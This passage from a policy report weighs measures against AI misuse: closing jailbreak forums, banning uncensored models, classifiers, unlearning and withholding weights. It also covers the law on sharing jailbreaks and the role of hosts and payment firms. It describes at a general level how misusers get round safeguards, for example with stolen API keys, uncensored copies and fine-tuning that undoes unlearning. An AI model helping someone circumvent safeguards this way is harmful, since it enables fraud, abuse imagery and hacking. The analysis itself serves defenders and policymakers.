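Fixing software also makes restricted access useful, even though open-weight models soon catch up. UK AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when misusers can use it cheaply. Its value depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose defenders with early access to a hosted model find 1,000 serious vulnerabilities, and a comparable open-weight model appears five months later. If software makers fix 100 a month, 500 will still be open when misusers can look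 for them too, whereas fixing 200 a month would close them all by then.

Measures that protect the target do not exist for every harm. Banks can reduce fraud by delaying suspicious payments, but a woman has no similar defense against a classmate who makes fake nude images of her. For such abuse, safeguards in the image tools and action against the sites that host them matter much more.

### The measures compared

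Each measure in the table is rated by its effect on someone actively trying to misuse AI. Almost all of the measures work better against newcomers.

| Measure | What it removes | How soon a misuser can replace it | Strength of the evidence | Burden on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a jailbreak forum | A meeting place and its archive | Probably hours or days | Good for drug markets, almost none for jailbreaks | Moderate, since members lose lawful discussion too |
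| Seizing a seller's website | A shopfront | About a day, judging by booters | Good for booters, weak for AI sellers | Very low |
| Police advertisements | Some newcomers' interest | Does not apply | One British campaign against booters | Very low |
| Deleting uncensored models and banning redistributors | Easy downloads | At once for people with copies, days or weeks for others | Moderate, from counts of surviving files | Low to moderate |
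| Classifiers | A hosted model's help with the subjects they cover | Many hours of expert work, or minutes with a less protected model | Good in tests, little from real misuse | Very low for narrow subjects, high for whole fields |
| Rapid patching | A known jailbreak | When someone finds the next one | Good for single jailbreaks, weak for the overall effect | Low, with some extra refusals |
| Account bans | An account | Minutes, with a bought or stolen key | Weak | Low, but severe for people banned by mistake |
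| Identity checks and restricted access | The strongest models, for people without approval | Four to seven months for hacking, or sooner with a stolen account | Indirect | High for those left out |
| Withdrawing a hosted model | The whole model | At once for tasks that other models can do | One case | Very high |
| Filtering training data | Specialised knowledge in a new open-weight model | After long retraining, or at once with an unfiltered model as capable | Good laboratory results, mainly in biology | Low, except for specialists |
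| Tamper-resistant unlearning | A dangerous ability in a new open-weight model | After several hundred steps of fine-tuning | Good evidence that current versions fail | Low, except for specialists |
| Withholding weights | The chance to run the model privately | Four to seven months for hacking | Moderate, from comparisons of models | High for researchers and firms that need their own copy |
| Fixing software faster | The vulnerability itself | When someone finds another | Strong for each vulnerability, unmeasured for AI misuse overall | Low, mostly the work of updating |

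## What does closing these forums cost, and when is it lawful?

Reddit loses almost nothing by banning a jailbreak forum, but AI companies and researchers lose a source of information, and members who have broken no law lose a place to talk. Police have less freedom to act than Reddit, because sharing a jailbreak is usually not a crime.

### Losing sight of what works

AI companies can read public forums for free to see which jailbreaks people are using. They can patch the ones that work and use the rest to train filters like Piet and colleagues' detector.

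Companies take longer to learn about jailbreaks that people share privately. In Shen and colleagues' data, the one family of prompts that Discord users agreed to keep private took almost five times as long as usual to reach a public website.

Suppose a closure makes some people stop posting and drives the rest into private channels, where each prompt lasts k times as long before a company patches it. The number of prompts working at any moment falls only if

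**share of posting that stops > 1 − 1/k**

More than half the posting has to stop if private prompts last twice as long, and 80 percent has to stop if they last five times as long.

This loss matters only if companies read the forums. Some seem to make little use of them, since FAR.AI jailbroke their models partly with material that was easy to find there. Nobody can patch uncensored models once they are downloaded, so the models' public pages mainly help people count them.

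Closing these forums would hurt researchers more than companies, because researchers have no customer logs to study instead. Nearly everything known about how jailbreaks spread comes from public posts. If members of the next large forum to be closed move to invitation-only servers, researchers will find it harder to learn whether the closure worked.

Police face a similar choice between seizing a site and watching it. Seizing it can give them its user records once, as in the April 2026 booter operation. If they watch it instead, they can keep collecting evidence, but the crimes continue in the meantime, which Dutch police accepted when they ran the Hansa drug market. The case for watching a jailbreak forum is different, because most of what officers would see there is lawful conversation. AI companies would gain more than police from reading the forum, and they don't need police powers to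 do so.

### The case for jailbreaks and uncensored models

Security testers use jailbreaks to check whether a client's chatbot is safe, and researchers need uncensored models to measure what people could do by misusing them. A well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator told VentureBeat in 2024 that responsible testing of this kind is the best chance of finding dangerous weaknesses before they get out of control.

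Other defenders object to the refusals themselves. Eric Hartford, who published some of the first popular uncensored models, wrote in a 2023 blog post that software on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster and his knife do. He also argued that mainstream models' refusals reflect the values of the American companies that train them, that other cultures and political groups deserve their own models, and that a novelist may need a model that can write a convincing villain.

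Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their safeguards block some legitimate work in biology or security, so people whose lawful work is blocked have an ordinary reason to want an uncensored model. Counts by 10a Labs and in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also suggest that most applications developers build on uncensored models are for something other than crime.

The security expert Alan Woodward gives the usual reply, that publishing a model for everyone differs from what a determined person can do alone. A model also differs from the knife in Hartford's comparison, which only one person can use at a time. Gorwa and Veale (2024) note in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that someone can connect a generative model to automated systems that spread its output across the internet.

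This reply is stronger when models are harder to alter. When altering a model took expertise, a published altered copy gave most people something they could not have made themselves. Since late 2025, people have been able to alter many models with a single command, so a published copy saves them much less work. The reply still holds for the largest models, such as GLM-5.3, which are expensive to alter.

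### Why hosts find models hard to judge

Hugging Face faced this argument in 2022, before it had a policy for such cases. A YouTuber had trained a model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's notorious political board, then used it to post there over 30,000 times. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's chief executive disliked the experiment but was at first willing to keep the model online if its maker added warnings and disabled the page where visitors could try it. Staff later blocked the model completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

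The YouTuber had started from GPT-J, the same open-weight model that WormGPT's developer used the next year. A host looking only at GPT-J could not have predicted either result.

Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host could judge, each similar to a standard that courts use.

| What the host judges | Similar legal standard | Difficulty with an uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
| The use its maker intended | Intent | The maker can describe it innocently |
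| Misuse that has already happened | Knowledge | People run it privately, so the host rarely hears of misuse |
| Uses that are possible or likely | Strict liability (responsibility without fault) | Almost any capable model could help with some crime |

Intended use is the easiest criterion to judge, because the host can read the model's title and description. The other two require staff who can investigate events elsewhere or predict them. A host with thousands of uncensored models and a small staff will probably rely on descriptions, even though descriptions are the easiest evidence to fake.

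GitHub, the code-sharing site, had the same trouble with hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email software, while hacking groups were already exploiting the weaknesses. Security researchers, who routinely publish such code once a fix exists, objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then proposed to ban tools that supported ongoing attacks, but after consulting users it settled on a narrower rule against attackers using its own servers to deliver malware. That rule covers activity on GitHub, which its staff can check, rather than what somebody might do with the code later. An equivalent rule for a model host would leave most uncensored models online.

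Hosts can also remove too much. In 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that GitHub take down youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading YouTube videos. GitHub complied, then restored the program after public protest and legal advice that it did not violate copyright law's ban on tools for bypassing technical locks. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight such demands. Few people who publish models could pay for similar legal advice, and those who use pseudonyms would have to give their real names to file a formal objection.

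A vague rule makes political removals easier. In 2023 Hugging Face deleted a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited a ban on "religious and political activities" in the licence of the software behind the model. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such a model as legitimate satire.

### Is sharing a jailbreak a crime?

US, UK and EU law contain no general offence of sharing a jailbreak prompt or an uncensored model. Prosecutors would have to base a case on what the person intended, what the material was for, or how the person got access to the AI.

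| Conduct | Likely legal position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Posting a general-purpose jailbreak | Usually lawful |
| Using a jailbreak on one's own account | A breach of the provider's terms, and probably not a crime in itself |
| Using a stolen API key | A crime in the US, the UK and the EU |
| Publishing an uncensored text model | Usually lawful |
| Supplying a model made to produce child abuse images | A specific offence in the UK once the law takes effect, and a matter for more general laws elsewhere |

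In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or reach parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not break this law by looking up information they are entitled to see, even for a forbidden purpose. People who type a jailbreak into their own account are in a similar position, because they are allowed to use the chatbot but are misusing it. A prosecutor could argue that the chatbot's refusal is a technical barrier, especially if the jailbreak exposed another customer's data. No court appears to have decided whether jailbreaking a chatbot violates the Act.

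Stolen access is a much easier case. Microsoft relied on the same Act, among other laws, when it sued Storm-2139.

A provider's terms of service are a contract. A user who breaks them can lose the account or be sued, but the terms don't bind someone who only reads a forum or runs another developer's model at home. Some open-weight models have licences that forbid harmful uses. Gorwa and Veale explain that such terms are more likely to be enforceable if users have to accept them before downloading. But a licence can't physically stop anyone, and a developer would have to find out who broke it before enforcing it.

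The First Amendment protects most published instructions, with narrow exceptions such as inciting imminent crime or knowingly helping someone commit a particular crime. US courts treated computer code as speech in disputes over encryption around 2000, but it is unclear whether they would treat model weights the same way.

Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*, reports that a federal appeals court applied this protection to AI-generated child abuse images in October 2026. The court found a constitutional right to possess such images privately at home if they show no real person. The judge seemed uneasy with the result and invited the Supreme Court to revisit the precedents behind it. The ruling concerns images, not the models that make them, and it does not protect supplying either. But a US law against merely possessing such a model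 would probably face a serious challenge.

State laws add some uncertainty. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 laws on fake intimate images and found that several punish "creation" without making clear who in the AI supply chain counts as a creator, which might include the person who uploaded the model. Florida's attorney general has proposed making AI developers criminally liable when their chatbots help with crimes, according to WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots* (2026). That would put more of the legal risk on the company behind a model.

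**United Kingdom.** British law covers tools more broadly. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to supply an "article", including electronic data, intending that someone use it for hacking or believing that someone is likely to. The maximum sentence is two years. The Fraud Act 2006 has a similar offence for articles made for use in fraud. Posting a malware-writing jailbreak on a crime forum could plausibly break the Computer Misuse Act, but posting a general jailbreak on Reddit probably would not.

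Terrorism law goes further because it covers information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Gorwa and Veale think a language model able to restate a bomb-making manual would probably qualify. Read literally, the law could cover many ordinary models, so in practice much would depend on prosecutors' judgement and the defence of reasonable excuse.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains the most specific offence. It forbids making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. That wording appears to cover a jailbreak prompt written for this purpose as well as an altered image model. A general image model that somebody could misuse is not covered unless it was made or adapted to create such images, so the offence depends on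 intended use, the easiest of Gorwa and Veale's tests.

People have a defence if they did not know or suspect what the thing was, or if they received it unasked and did not keep it for long. Other defences cover investigating or preventing crime and the work of the security services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. A host commits no offence if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removes the file promptly once it finds out. The Act extends the offence to Scotland and Northern Ireland, but the official text of Part 5 still marked it as not in force in late August 2026.

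A separate set of offences covers tools that make fake nude images of adults. The law firm DWF's briefing for police, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists offences on intimate "image generators" among the changes already in force, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on applying them. Users can also commit a crime without having any tool, because since February 2026 it has been an offence to create such an image or ask someone else to create one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force the section of an earlier Act that contains this offence.

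**European Union.** A 2013 directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally supply programs designed mainly for hacking, if they intend others to use them that way. A general-purpose uncensored model would rarely meet that description, but one advertised by its maker for ransomware might.

The Digital Services Act tells hosts what to do about illegal content, but other laws define what is illegal. A host can become liable if it knows about illegal material and does not act quickly. It has no general duty to search for such material, but it must give people a way to report it. An uncensored text model that breaks no law can therefore stay up unless the host's own rules forbid it. If the host removes the model, it must tell the uploader why.

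The heaviest duties, such as assessing risks to society, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. They argue that the threshold suits social media but is poorly suited to platforms that host models, because a model can affect many people through a few developers.

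The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap. It puts duties on companies that develop or use AI, and Gorwa and Veale found that model hosts fit neither group in a draft of the Act. A separate law on market surveillance lets regulators order hosts to take down products. People who alter models mostly escape the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models. Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as its new developer only if the work takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

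Under these laws, police normally need evidence of a crime to seize a forum. They may have it for a seller who uses stolen keys, but not for a community that swaps general jailbreaks. Reddit doesn't need such evidence to close a forum, so a company will usually decide whether to close a jailbreak forum.

### Decisions without a court

Some of those companies have little to do with AI. Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks that handle payments for online shops, and a bank can face a penalty if one of its customers breaks them. Suppose a bank earns $500 a month from a small site and expects a $25,000 penalty if the site breaks the rules. The penalty would cancel more than four years of that income, so the bank has good reason to drop the site on suspicion alone.

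Disruption often starts with outside pressure. Ding and colleagues cite letters in which US state attorneys general urged payment companies and search engines to act against fake intimate images. Civitai cited pressure from payment companies when it banned AI models of real people.

Hosting and security companies decide in a similar way, as Cloudflare did with Kiwi Farms. On August 31, 2022, Cloudflare argued publicly that a company like it should not stop protecting sites because it finds them offensive. Three days later it blocked the forum, saying threats to people's lives were growing faster than the police could respond. Its chief executive called this a dangerous decision for Cloudflare to make.

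Speed is the best argument for leaving such decisions to companies. A payment company can act within a day, across borders, against an anonymous seller. Courts are slow and usually need someone to sue or charge. Losing a provider can also have a lasting effect. MrDeepfakes, for example, never returned. Companies are also generally free to choose their customers.

But a site that loses payment services may get no hearing and never see the evidence against it, and it has few alternatives if the large card networks refuse it. Companies under pressure also remove lawful material. In July 2025 the games site itch.io hid all its adult titles from search while it worked out which ones its payment companies would accept. Cloudflare said that after it dropped two earlier sites, authoritarian governments asked it much more often to drop human rights groups, sometimes quoting its own reasons back to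 it.

Officials can also act through private companies to avoid having to persuade a judge. In 2015 a US appeals court ordered a sheriff to stop pressing Visa and Mastercard to cut off Backpage, a classified advertising site. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech, though they may still try to persuade them. It can be hard to tell whether a letter from an attorney general is persuasion or coercion.

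For jailbreaks, payment pressure also tends to affect the wrong people. Free forums need no payments, and most sellers already take cryptocurrency. The pressure falls most on sites like Civitai, which operate openly, accept cards and host a great deal of lawful work. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets users demand reasons when such a site removes their models. The Act does not cover payment companies, so the site has no equivalent right against a payment company that forced the removal.
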